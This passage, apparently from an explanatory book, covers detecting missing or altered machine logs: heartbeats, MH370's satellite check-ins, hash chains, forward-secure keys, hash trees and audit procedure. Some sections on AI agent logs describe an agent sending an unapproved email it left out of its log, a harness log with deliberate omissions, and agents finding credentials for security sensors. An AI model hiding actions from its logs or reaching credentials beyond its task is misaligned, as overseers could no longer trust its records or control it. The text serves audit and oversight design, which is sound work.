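*Sequence numbers* help distinguish files the machine never wrote from files lost on the way. Suppose the robot's 14:00 file was number 311 and the next file arrives at 18:00. If its number is 312, the robot wrote no files in between, probably because it was off. If its number is 315, the robot wrote three files that never arrived. The monitor can detect a gap in the numbers only when a later file arrives, so they don't help with a machine that never reports again.

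If the robot keeps every file until the monitor confirms receipt, it can send the missing ones later. At 360 KB an hour, one gigabyte holds almost four months of files, so files are delayed rather than lost when the link fails. Late files also make continued silence more informative, because once the network is back and the other robots have sent their stored files, the outage no longer explains why one robot is still silent.

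NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, launched in 1998, tested a heartbeat system that could replace routine telemetry with one of four radio tones. The tones indicated only how urgently the ground needed to collect data, from "all is well" to "help needed at once". Each tone carried two bits of information, which a ground station can pick up from a signal too weak for normal telemetry. New Horizons later used a similar weekly tone while it hibernated on its way to Pluto.

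The tones save antenna time because the onboard software assesses the spacecraft's condition. If the software doesn't recognise a fault, the spacecraft still sends the "all is well" tone. If no tone arrives, engineers can't rule out most of the usual explanations, including an antenna pointing the wrong way and a problem at the receiving station.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

A transfer can also be missing because of a failure on the receiving side. In autumn 2024, Microsoft told its cloud customers that it had failed to collect some of their security logs between 2 and 19 September. The gaps affected several products, including the one that records who signs in to a customer's systems.

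The customers' systems were working normally. A bug in Microsoft's own log-collection software stopped some of its programs from uploading log data. The programs kept collecting entries and storing them locally, and after a restart they sent what they had stored. Where local storage had filled up before the restart, they had overwritten the oldest entries, which nobody could recover.

The loss was partial, which made it hard for customers to notice. Entries continued to arrive in smaller numbers, and a security team that sees fewer suspicious sign-ins for two weeks may conclude that fewer occurred. Alerts that depended on the missing entries did not go off.

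A customer could have found the fault by comparing the number of entries written with the number received, or by creating a harmless test event every hour and checking that it arrived. Such a test covers the whole path, including the parts that belong to someone else. A heartbeat from the customer's machines would not have revealed the fault, because those machines were working.

### MH370: hourly check-ins from a missing aircraft

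Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, took off from Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:42 UTC on 7 March 2014 (8 March in Malaysia). It sent its last automatic position report at 17:07, and air traffic controllers lost contact at about 17:22. Searchers first looked in the Gulf of Thailand, around its last reported position.

The aircraft was still flying. Military radar had recorded it crossing back over the Malay Peninsula, then heading north-west along the Malacca Strait until 18:22. Three minutes later, the terminal that connects the aircraft to a communications satellite logged on to the network again.

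MH370's satellite terminal was unreachable for between 20 and 78 minutes, according to *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight* (Holland, 2017). Someone with only the satellite records could have mistaken this silence for a crash.

From then on, the satellite network checked whether the terminal was still there. *The Search for MH370* (Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues, 2014) describes how Inmarsat, the satellite operator, did this. If a terminal sent nothing for an hour, the ground station asked it to respond. If the terminal did not respond, the network removed it from the list of active terminals. The checks were meant to keep that list up to date, and neither the request nor the response contained a position.

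The ground station in Perth, Australia, recorded the following:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since previous event | Frequency offset (Hz) | Distance from satellite (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25:27 | Terminal logs on | – | 142 | 36,910 |
| 18:39:52 | Phone call from the ground, unanswered | 14 | 88 | not recorded |
| 19:41:00 | Terminal answers a check | 61 | 111 | 36,750 |
| 20:41:02 | Terminal answers a check | 60 | 141 | 36,790 |
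| 21:41:24 | Terminal answers a check | 60 | 168 | 36,950 |
| 22:41:19 | Terminal answers a check | 60 | 204 | 37,240 |
| 23:13:58 | Phone call from the ground, unanswered | 33 | 217 | not recorded |
| 00:10:58 | Terminal answers a check | 57 | 252 | 37,800 |
| 00:19:29 | Terminal logs on | 9 | 182 | 37,860 |
| 01:15:56 | Terminal does not answer | 56 | – | – |

(The distances follow from the recorded signal timings and the satellite's known positions. The next part of this section works through one of them.)

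The gaps between distance measurements are irregular because the timer restarted whenever the terminal sent anything. Nobody on the aircraft answered the two phone calls, but the terminal automatically exchanged signals with the ground during each one, which postponed the next check. The calls produced no timing measurement, so two of the gaps lasted 76 and 90 minutes.

The check-ins show that the terminal had electrical power until at least 00:19, about seven hours after controllers lost contact. The aircraft's navigation system was also working, because the terminal needed its position and direction to keep the antenna pointed at the satellite. The changing distances show that the aircraft was moving at speed. But the terminal would have sent the same answers whether a pilot, a hijacker or the autopilot was flying, and whether or not the people on board were alive.

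The unanswered check at 01:15:56 shows only that contact had ended sometime in the previous 56 minutes. At 830 km/h, a plausible cruising speed, the aircraft could have covered about 780 km in that time. Inmarsat has since cut the timer to 15 minutes, which would reduce this distance to about 210 km.

Other evidence places the end of the flight close to 00:19. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *MH370* (2014), the aircraft had by then been in the air for 7 hours and 38 minutes and was probably out of fuel. About 90 seconds after the 18:25 log-on, the ground station had received signals from the in-flight entertainment system. It received none after the 00:19 log-on, which suggested to the bureau that the aircraft lost all generated power soon afterwards.

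### From a delay to a ring

For most messages, the ground station recorded a *burst timing offset*, which is how late the signal arrived compared with a standard expected time. A longer delay means the aircraft is farther from the satellite. After the loss of Air France 447, Inmarsat had suggested recording this offset.

To turn the offset into a distance, Ashton and colleagues needed the fixed part of the delay, which they call the bias. They calculated it from 17 signals the aircraft sent while on the ground in Kuala Lumpur, where they knew its exact position. The average was −495,679 microseconds. The bias is negative because the recorded offset leaves out most of the signal's journey, and subtracting the bias adds that part back.

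At 00:11, the offset was 18,040 microseconds:

total delay = 18,040 − (−495,679) = 513,719 microseconds

In that time, about half a second, the signal travelled from Perth to the satellite, down to the aircraft, and back the same way. Multiplying by the speed of light and halving the result gives the one-way distance from Perth to the aircraft by way of the satellite:

299,792 km/s × 0.513719 s / 2 ≈ 77,005 km

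The satellite was 39,201 km from Perth at the time. Subtracting this leaves about 37,803 km from the satellite to the aircraft.

All the points on Earth at that distance from the satellite form a ring with a radius of about 4,800 km, measured along the ground, and a length of more than 27,000 km. The timing does not show where on the ring the aircraft was, but the aircraft's earlier position and top speed rule out much of it. Investigators call the remaining part an *arc*.

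The distance is quite accurate. In the 17 test signals, the largest error was less than 9 km, and the ATSB allowed 10 km on either side of each arc. The recorded offsets come in steps of 20 microseconds, each corresponding to 3 km. Investigators therefore had a good measure of the aircraft's distance from the satellite but knew very little about where it was along the arc.

The aircraft crossed each of the seven rings at a different time, so the rings do not meet at a single point and only limit the paths it could have flown. A fast aircraft on a straight course and a slower one on a curved course can cross the same arcs at the same moments. More frequent check-ins would have ruled out some detours, but each would still have given only a ring. Ashton and colleagues point out that newer Inmarsat terminals regularly report their position, because their network uses many narrow beams and has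 to choose the right one. A single such report at 00:11 would have narrowed down the aircraft's location more than any number of timing measurements.

### North or south?

Because the satellite was almost above the equator, the rings extend about as far north as south. The timings fitted a flight towards Kazakhstan as well as one into the southern Indian Ocean. To choose between them, Inmarsat used the *burst frequency offset*, the difference between the frequency at which a signal arrived and the frequency the ground station expected.

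Motion changes the frequency of a signal through the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren sound higher as it approaches. An aircraft terminal corrects for its own motion before it transmits, and a perfect correction would remove any effect of the route on the frequency. But the terminal calculated its correction for a satellite fixed above the equator, and the satellite actually moved up to 1,200 km north and south of the equator every day. The correction was therefore slightly wrong, and by a different amount on a northern route than on a southern one.

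Inmarsat worked in the opposite direction from the timing calculation, taking a possible route, calculating the offsets it would have produced, and comparing them with the recorded ones. The northern route matched up to 18:25, but the southern one matched better at the 18:40 phone call and for the rest of the flight. For one southern route that Ashton and colleagues tried, at a constant 450 knots (830 km/h), the calculated offsets were within 3 Hz of all five measurements between 19:41 and 00:11.

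The calculation worked even though the differences were very small. An error of 5 Hz in a signal of 1.6 billion Hz is about three parts in a billion. The satellite passed through the Earth's shadow during the flight, which cooled its electronics and shifted the frequency. The frequency correction in Perth was also wrong, because the equipment there did not accept southern latitudes and engineers had entered a northern one. Neither problem mattered for phone calls, but Inmarsat had to measure and remove both effects.

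The team then tested the method on flights whose routes it knew. Another Malaysia Airlines aircraft, flying to Amsterdam that night, produced offsets within 7 Hz of those predicted. ATSB describes a further check that ignored the timing measurements. Investigators generated 1,000 paths in all directions from the last radar position and found that only those ending in the southern Indian Ocean matched the recorded frequencies. Debris that later washed up on the western shores of the Indian Ocean also supports the southern route.

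The frequencies were much less useful for finding the exact spot. By itself, an uncertainty of 7 Hz corresponds to 28 degrees of direction or 9 degrees of latitude (about 1,000 km). Combining all the measurements narrows this, but an error of 1 Hz in the terminal's fixed frequency bias still moves the end of the flight about 100 km along the last arc. Ashton and colleagues give an example route that ends at 34.7° south and 93.0° east, but they stress that many other routes are just as valid.

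Where the aircraft turned south is also unknown. *How to find MH370?* (2018), an independent analysis, argues that the signals from 18:25 and 18:40 can't be interpreted precisely without assumptions, since radar no longer supplied the aircraft's height, speed and course. On that view, systematic analysis can begin only at 19:41, more than an hour after the last radar contact.

### The last eight seconds

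The terminal sent its final log-on request at 00:19:29 and a follow-up message eight seconds later. The ATSB thinks a power failure most likely caused the log-on. When the second engine ran out of fuel, the terminal would have lost power until a small backup generator started. Starting the generator takes about a minute and restarting the terminal about 2 minutes 40 seconds, so the engine would have stopped nearly four minutes before the follow-up message.

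Holland used the frequencies of the two messages to estimate how fast the aircraft was descending. The terminal corrects for horizontal but not vertical motion, so a descent lowers the frequency offset. Every 100 feet per minute of descent (0.5 metres a second) lowered the offset by about 1.7 Hz at the aircraft's position. The offset would have been about 260 Hz in level flight to the south, but the recorded values were 182 Hz and then −2 Hz.

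Taken at face value, these offsets mean a descent of 23 metres a second, increasing to 78 metres a second within eight seconds. An airliner normally descends at around 10. However, a terminal that has just restarted transmits at a slightly wrong frequency until its electronics warm up. Holland studied earlier restarts of the same unit to see how large this error could be, and also considered the possibility that the terminal had not lost power for long enough to cool down. The final ranges cover both cases:

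| Message | Lowest possible descent rate | Highest possible descent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 00:19:29 | 2,900 ft/min (15 m/s) | 14,800 ft/min (75 m/s) |
| 00:19:37 | 13,800 ft/min (70 m/s) | 25,300 ft/min (129 m/s) |

Even the lowest descent rate estimated for the second message is several times the normal rate, so the conclusion that the aircraft was falling fast does not depend on why the terminal restarted. Holland concludes that the wreck should lie fairly close to the last arc. The messages cover only eight seconds, so they cannot rule out that somebody regained control afterwards.

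### Where the assumptions led the search

The ATSB had to choose a search area before Holland published this analysis. Its main assumption was that nobody controlled the aircraft after the second engine stopped. In that case, the aircraft would have entered a spiral and hit the water near the arc. In earlier loss-of-control accidents, the aircraft always hit within 20 nautical miles (37 km) of where the emergency began. A pilot who kept control could have glided for more than 100 nautical miles (185 km).

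The choice determined how much of the arc the searchers could cover. With 60,000 square kilometres to search, a strip wide enough for every possible glide would have been only 130 km long. An uncontrolled descent required a strip only 93 km wide, which could be 650 km long. ATSB chose the narrow strip and gave practicality as one of its reasons. It also stressed that it assumed an uncontrolled descent only to define a search area, and that accident investigators need not make the same assumption.

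Searching near the arc first was sensible, even for someone who doubted that the descent was uncontrolled. If a controlled glide and an uncontrolled descent were equally likely, each square kilometre near the arc would still be about six times as likely to contain the wreck as one farther out. This is a reason to look there first, but it does not make an uncontrolled descent any more probable.

Independent evidence supports an uncontrolled end to the flight. The aircraft had several working ways to call for help, and nobody used them for seven hours. The satellite data suggest that it made no large turns after about 19:15. This resembles accidents in which the crew lost consciousness and the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out. The rapid descent at 00:19 is also consistent with such an accident. ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) also concludes from the debris that the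 aircraft was not set up for a controlled landing on water.

The evidence for a pilot at the controls comes mainly from the beginning of the flight. Malaysia's official investigation found that the aircraft was under manual control when it left its route (The Maritime Executive, *MH370*, 2018), but could not establish whether anyone other than the pilots was flying it. Investigators thought system faults alone were unlikely to have caused the course changes (AIN, *Manual Inputs Likely Changed MH370 Flight Path*, 2018). The ATSB noted that somebody might have switched the satellite terminal's power off and on by hand before 18:25.

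None of this shows who, if anyone, was flying six hours later. A conscious pilot who held a steady course and ignored the phone would have produced the same check-ins as an unconscious one. Holland's analysis is the best evidence on the last minutes, and in my view it favours an uncontrolled descent but doesn't settle the matter.

The searches have tested these assumptions but not confirmed them. Crews examined more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed before the three governments involved suspended the work in January 2017, 1,046 days after the aircraft disappeared. They looked more closely at the 82 most promising of 661 places of interest in the sonar images and found four shipwrecks but no aircraft. The ATSB then used the drift of the debris to identify an area of less than 25,000 square kilometres as the most likely location. The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched from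 January to May 2018 and did not find the aircraft either.

An empty search is evidence in the same way as a missing transfer. Suppose investigators had been 80% sure that the wreck lay in the area they searched, and that sonar would detect it there 95% of the time. After finding nothing, they should put the probability that it is there at only 17%:

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) ≈ 17%

The result does not show which assumption was wrong. The aircraft may have glided beyond the strip, or it may have flown at a different speed or on a different course and come down close to the arc but farther along it. Sonar may also have missed the wreck in rough terrain.

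Ocean Infinity returned in 2025 to search a new area of 15,000 square kilometres. By January 2026, it had surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres in 28 days of work without finding the wreck (Malay Mail, *New MH370 search in southern Indian Ocean yields no clues*, 2026). Malaysia extended the contract to June 2027, and the company will receive $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing if it doesn't (ABC News, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive*, 2026).

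The search of the remaining 7,429 square kilometres resumed on 6 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026), and Ocean Infinity has 60 working days to complete it. If the company finds the flight recorders and they are still readable, investigators can check the reconstructed route against a full record, as they did with Air France 447.

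## How a monitor can tell whether a log was changed

Suppose the operator finds the inspection robot the next morning, switched off in a car park, with its log from 14:00 onwards still in memory. The log has spent a night outside the operator's control. Before using it to explain the departure, the operator has to check four separate properties:

| Property | Question about the lines from 14:00 to 14:20 | What can answer it |
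|---|---|---|
| Truth | Was the robot really where each line puts it? | A record from another system, such as a door controller |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed a line since the robot wrote it? | A mathematical fingerprint of the log, held elsewhere |
| Completeness | Are all 1,200 lines there, and did the robot do anything it never logged? | Line numbers for missing lines, another system's record for the rest |
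| Timing | Was the robot's clock right? | A comparison with another clock |

A log can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a robot with a damaged map may write false lines that nobody changes. Suppliers who call their logs tamper-proof usually mean integrity. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises buyers who hear this claim to ask which record the agent does not write.

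### A chain of hashes

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

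h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far. As a toy example, suppose the hash function adds the previous hash to the new entry, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The entries are the robot's distance from its charger in metres, and the chain starts at 0. Entry 1 has the hash 144 and entry 2 is 17, so entry 2 gives (144 + 17)² = 25,921 and its hash is 921. The last two columns show the same chain after entry 2 has been changed from 17 to 13.

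| Entry | Original reading | Original hash | Altered reading | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 17 | 921 | 13 | 649 |
| 3 | 23 | 136 | 23 | 584 |
| 4 | 31 | 889 | 31 | 225 |

To check the log, the monitor recalculates the chain from the beginning. If only the reading has changed, the stored hash of 921 no longer matches it and the check fails at entry 2. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides what AI agents may do and runs this kind of check on its log of decisions. The system reports where the first break is and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or changed content.

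If someone also recalculates the later hashes to match the new reading, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 225 instead of 889. Only a person who kept the 889 can detect the change. A hash chain alone therefore doesn't protect a log from someone who controls all of it, and *aiAuthZ* lets operators store the latest hash separately.

### What the 14:00 transfer protects

At 14:00 the robot sent the central monitor its log file, including the hash of the line from 13:59:59. After that, nobody with possession of the robot could change an earlier line unnoticed, because the hashes recomputed from the altered log would no longer match the one the monitor held.

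The operator also has a copy of those earlier lines and can compare them. The hash is more useful to outsiders, such as an insurer who doubts that the operator's copy is unaltered, but someone other than the operator has to hold it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs itself may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes sealed records of AI agents' runs that carry a timestamp from an outside authority.

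The lines from 14:00 to 14:20 don't have this protection because they were written after the last transfer, so the monitor holds no hash that covers them. Any version of those lines that continues from the 14:00 hash would form a valid chain, and the monitor has to rely on the machine to have kept them unchanged.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which presents a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests basing the interval between hash deposits on risk. A high-risk robot might deposit its latest hash after every privileged action, while a low-risk simulator might do so only at the end of each mission.

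A robot can send a hash of its log more often than the log itself. Adding a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte line number to the one-minute heartbeat would raise the heartbeat's daily total from 72 KB to 124 KB and leave about a minute of the log open to undetected changes instead of an hour. The monitor could not reconstruct lines from the hash, so lines not yet transferred would still be lost if the robot were destroyed.

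### Keys that change after every entry

Machines that are often offline need another way to protect the entries they have not sent yet. Bellare and Yee (2001), in work that dates back to 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use a secret key that keeps changing. Schneier and Kelsey's version has three steps:

1. When the log opens, the machine and a trusted server agree on a secret starting key, A(0).
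2. For each entry, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new hash. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key.
3. The machine calculates the next key from the current one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases the current one.

The server knows A(0), so it can recalculate every key and check every code. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest key and cannot run the hash function backwards to get the earlier ones. The intruder can still delete earlier entries but cannot replace them with valid new ones. The scheme also encrypts the entries, so the intruder cannot read the old ones.

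It doesn't protect anything the machine writes after the takeover, and Schneier and Kelsey argue that no security measure could. How much of the robot's log is protected therefore depends on when somebody else took control:

| Protection | Takeover at 14:20 | Takeover at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash sent every hour | None of the 1,200 lines | None of the 1,200 lines |
| Hourly hash and changing keys | All 1,200 lines against changes, but the last ones may be missing | The first 600 lines, with the same exception |
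| The same, plus a hash and line number every minute | As above, and the monitor can also detect missing lines up to the last heartbeat before the takeover | The same for the first 600 lines |

The operator usually doesn't know when the takeover happened, and may be reading the log to find out. If an intruder redirected the robot at 14:10, the log is unprotected for the ten minutes that would explain the departure. The keys are most useful when other evidence, such as a camera recording of a thief, shows when the takeover happened.

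Schneier and Kelsey say an operator can set the transfer interval according to how often they expect the machine to be taken over. An operator who expects a takeover every minute should send entries at least once or twice a minute, but one who expects them rarely can send entries much less often. With a fast, secure and reliable connection, the machine could send every entry immediately and would not need keys that change over time.

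The scheme needs extra storage for a hash and authentication code, which Ma and Tsudik put at 64 bytes per entry in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. This would add 230 KB to the robot's 360 KB hourly file.

### Why a missing tail is harder to notice

Changing entry 2 of the toy chain changed three hashes, but removing entry 4 leaves the remaining hashes as they were. The first three entries still form a valid chain that ends in 136, as they did before the robot wrote entry 4. The last entry in a log is unprotected because each entry is protected only by the ones after it.

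Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on artificial logs of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted events at ten positions, and the chain revealed the change at every position except the final event. The 90% detection rate depends on the choice of positions, since testing all 10,000 would presumably have given 99.99%. But the last entries before a machine stops reporting are often the ones an investigator needs most.

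Changing the keys over time doesn't reveal that entries were deleted from the end of a log, because every remaining entry still has a valid code. Ma and Tsudik found this weakness in both Bellare and Yee's scheme and Schneier and Kelsey's. It affects only entries that are still on the machine, and it exists because the server has no record of how many entries there should be.

There are several ways to tell the server:

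- *Write at a fixed rate.* Ma and Tsudik consider this wasteful for most logs, which record events as they happen, but the robot already writes one line a second. If it was running until 15:00, there should be 3,600 lines.
- *Write a closing entry.* Schneier and Kelsey's machine marks the end of each log and erases the key, so nobody can shorten a closed log unnoticed. However, a sudden loss of power also leaves a log without a closing entry.
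- *Keep one code for the whole log.* Ma and Tsudik combine each new code with the previous ones and erase the separate codes. A shortened log no longer matches the combined code. The drawback is that checking one entry means checking them all.
- *Send the line number elsewhere.* If a heartbeat reported line 1,140 and the recovered log ends at line 900, at least 240 lines are missing.

*Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents schemes that it describes as the first formally proven to protect against the loss of entries from the end of a log.

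Suppose the robot's log ends at 14:20. Somebody may have switched the robot off then, or it may have kept writing and lost the later lines. The hash chain looks the same in both cases, but a heartbeat at 14:25 would rule out a shutdown at 14:20. An AI agent's log is harder to judge because the agent does not write entries at a fixed rate. An agent that took 40 actions leaves the same log as one that took 43 and lost the last three entries.

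### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor cares about only one entry, because the proof has to include everything between that entry and the hash the auditor trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a tree instead. With four entries, the tree has two hashes at the middle level and one at the top, called the *root*:

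root = H(H(H(e1), H(e2)), H(H(e3), H(e4)))

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies e3, the hash of e4, and the combined hash of e1 and e2. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root the operator published earlier. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each level has half as many nodes as the one below it. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

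Crosby and Wallach's tree can grow as new entries arrive. A monitor can also check that today's root covers everything yesterday's root covered, using a proof of at most 40 hashes for a million entries. In their prototype, which held a log of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen entry was about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

The robot writes about 31.5 million lines a year, which fit into a tree with 25 levels. The operator could prove to an insurer what the robot logged at 14:19:59 by sending that line and 25 hashes, without handing over a year of the robot's movements.

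A hash tree protects a log only if somebody checks its roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log keeper who knows nobody will ever check a particular root is free to change the entries under it. Auditors don't have to check every root, as long as each has some chance of being checked. They also have to compare roots with one another, or get them from a public source, because the keeper could give different people different versions of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such alternate versions in their tests. Hash chains and trees detected none of them, but comparing the logs with roots stored outside the system detected all ten.

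### What a hash reveals about time

A hash chain lets a monitor check the order of log entries but not the accuracy of their timestamps. If a robot's clock is four minutes slow, the log records a 14:20 departure as 14:16, and every hash still matches.

Messages to and from the monitor limit the error in a robot's timestamps. If a hash arrives at 14:00 by the monitor's clock, the robot must have written the lines it covers before then. If the monitor sends back a random number and the robot logs it, the robot must have written any lines after that number later than the monitor sent it. With hourly exchanges, these limits only place a line within a one-hour window. With a heartbeat every minute, the monitor can compare the robot's timestamp with the arrival time and detect a four-minute error immediately.

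Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing a root at the end of each period, for example in a newspaper. Anyone can then prove, without the keeper's help, that an entry was added to the log during that period, and in what order. This shows when the entry was added, which may be later than the event it describes.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) has each machine report the quality of its clock in every batch of records. Anyone who uses the records to establish what happened between 14:00 and 14:20 then has to allow for the reported uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 30 seconds, a line marked 14:19:50 could describe something that happened after the robot left at 14:20.

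### A false entry stays false

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warns that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. An honest machine can also be wrong. If the robot's damaged map led it to record that it was indoors at 14:21, the hash chain proves only that the robot wrote that entry.

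Omissions cause the same problem, as Zhao shows with a short proof. Suppose an AI agent's log for a month lists two emails, both approved by a person. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. A verdict that all emails had approval, or that some did not, would be wrong in one of the cases. The only safe verdict is that the auditor cannot tell from the log. Signing the log doesn't help, because leaving out an email changes none of the signed entries.

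The usual safeguard is for a separate system to keep its own record, which the machine can't change. For the robot, this could be the door controller, and for the agent, the mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through. An auditor should check each record for entries missing from the other. An email that only the gateway recorded suggests a gap in the agent's log, and one that only the agent recorded may never have gone out.

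Some separate records are very simple. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can only reveal deletions, and that preventing them requires a medium that the machine can write to but not erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

A separate record can be misleading. If the door controller registered the robot's tag at 14:20, the robot probably left then, but someone could have carried the tag out without it. A separate record can also be missing for innocent reasons. In one of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of its approval records while moving them to new storage. An auditor who can't find an approval from that hour should report that the records were lost, not conclude that nobody gave the approval.

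### How separate is the second record?

Two systems that look separate can still fail together. Suppose each system's record is wrong or missing 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both records fail once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about once in 900 cases, or about 11 times as often.

| What the systems share | What can go wrong | How to check |
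|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One stolen password gives access to both records | Confirm that the robot's account cannot change or delete entries in the door log |
| Clock | One wrong time server shifts both records by the same amount | Compare each system with a third clock |
| Network | One broken access point silences both | Switch it off in a drill and see which entries survive |
| Administrator | One person can edit both | Let another department or company keep one of them |

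Shared credentials are the most serious of these, because they let one intruder make two records agree. Giving the two systems different passwords doesn't prevent this if both passwords are kept in one store, such as the one where OpenAI's agents found credentials for the security tool's sensors.

Zhao's email example shows a less obvious problem with credentials. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a member of staff may have used the account. The gateway is separate from the agent, but its record can't show who sent the fourth email because people share the agent's account. Giving the agent its own account, or having the gateway record which program connected, would show whether the agent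 sent it.

In the same example, a rule requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it. For one email, the approval server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. If the two clocks differed by five seconds, the email could have left before it was approved. A shared clock would make the two times easier to compare, although both could then be wrong. Zhao suggests that the gateway check the approval before it delivers an email. This avoids the problem because the order no longer depends on a clock.

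A shared network is less of a problem if each system stores its own entries until the connection returns. The door controller can then lose contact at the same moment as the robot and still have a record of the departure.

### What designers of agent logs have measured

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the log from an agent's *harness*, the software that runs the agent, contained 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. That difference is far too large to be chance, but 28 cases are too few to measure the outside log's detection rate precisely. A log that caught only 90% of such problems would still flag all 28 about one time in twenty.

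Tests of other designs have mostly measured how well they detect changes to stored records. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering, including changes to the final event, once they sealed events in batches of 100. These results come from a single run on artificial logs. An intruder who can cut off the end of the log remains a problem unless a copy exists elsewhere. The recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible for an agent that needs seconds per action.

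The team keeps roots outside the operator's control by storing them on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation can rewrite. At the fees they assume, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. On the cheaper network, the robot's 86,400 daily lines would cost about $2 a day and a fleet of 1,000 robots about $2,000 a day, with an unprotected period of 100 seconds. The team considers write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain makes sense mainly when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes.

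He and Yu's system keeps records about computer services for AI agents to read. It detected all 500 alterations they made to stored data. Because the system signs records in batches, this protection adds about 0.7 bytes per record, compared with 64 bytes in a scheme that signs each record. It also labels the answer to each query as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. An agent that finds no errors in the records can therefore tell whether they are good enough to support the conclusion that none occurred. These guarantees assume that the software writing the records and the collector receiving them are trustworthy, so they don't cover a machine that an intruder controls.

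Perfect scores in such tests mainly show that the software applies well-understood mathematics correctly. They don't measure what share of an agent's actions reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder cannot log an action that bypasses it. They suggest running the gateway between the agent and its tools on protected hardware that can prove which program is running, but they have not built this.

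Zhao has not tested the proposed audit method either, but describes how to test it. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations, then remove fields, entries or the whole second record. They would then count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including cases where the right verdict is that the remaining records are not enough to decide.

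## How to audit the logs after a machine has left its place or task

An audit reconstructs what a machine did from the surviving records and shows how well those records support each conclusion. A technician finds the inspection robot switched off in the car park at 8:00 the next morning. Switching it on to read the log would be a mistake, because at startup the robot may overwrite old entries, install an update, or send its waiting file and then delete it.

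Under NIST's current incident-response guidance, from April 2025, investigators should record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of everything they collect. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure for robots modelled on air accident investigation. Each robot would carry an "ethical black box" that records sensor readings, motor commands and internal decisions, with the time of each. Investigators would combine these records with witness statements to find causes rather than assign blame.

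An audit that follows this advice has eight steps:

1. Preserve the records, starting with those that will disappear soonest.
2. List every source, including the ones that are missing.
3. Put all the records on one clock.
4. Build a single timeline.
5. Mark each statement in it as recorded or inferred.
6. Test how complete the records are.
7. Compare rival explanations.
8. State what the audit cannot settle.

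### Preserve first, read later

Brezinski and Killalea's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002) advise investigators to collect before they analyse, and to begin with the most short-lived evidence. For the robot, the list of sources might look like this:

| Record | How long it lasts | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's working memory | Until shutdown | Its destination and planned route |
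| Wireless access point's connection list | 24 hours | When the robot lost contact |
| Car park camera | 3 days | Whether anyone was with the robot |
| Door controller's log | 30 days | When the robot's tag passed the exit |
| Task server's log | 90 days | Destinations that staff sent to the robot |
| Robot's stored log | Until the robot overwrites it | Position, speed, motor commands |

The contents of the robot's working memory are already lost. Its stored log is the most informative record left, but the operator can collect it later because nothing changes it while the robot is off. The access point will delete the entry for 14:20 that same afternoon, so the operator should save the access point's list first and then stop the camera system from erasing footage.

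A technician can then take out the robot's storage and copy it through a device that blocks writing to the original. If the original and the copy have the same hash, the auditor can work on the copy.

Switching off a robot that is still running erases its working memory, but leaving it on might let it drive away or let an intruder delete files. The guidelines advise collecting the evidence before shutting a computer down, but they were written for computers that don't move on their own. An operator whose robot is rolling towards a road should stop it before collecting evidence.

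### Tesla's missing crash file

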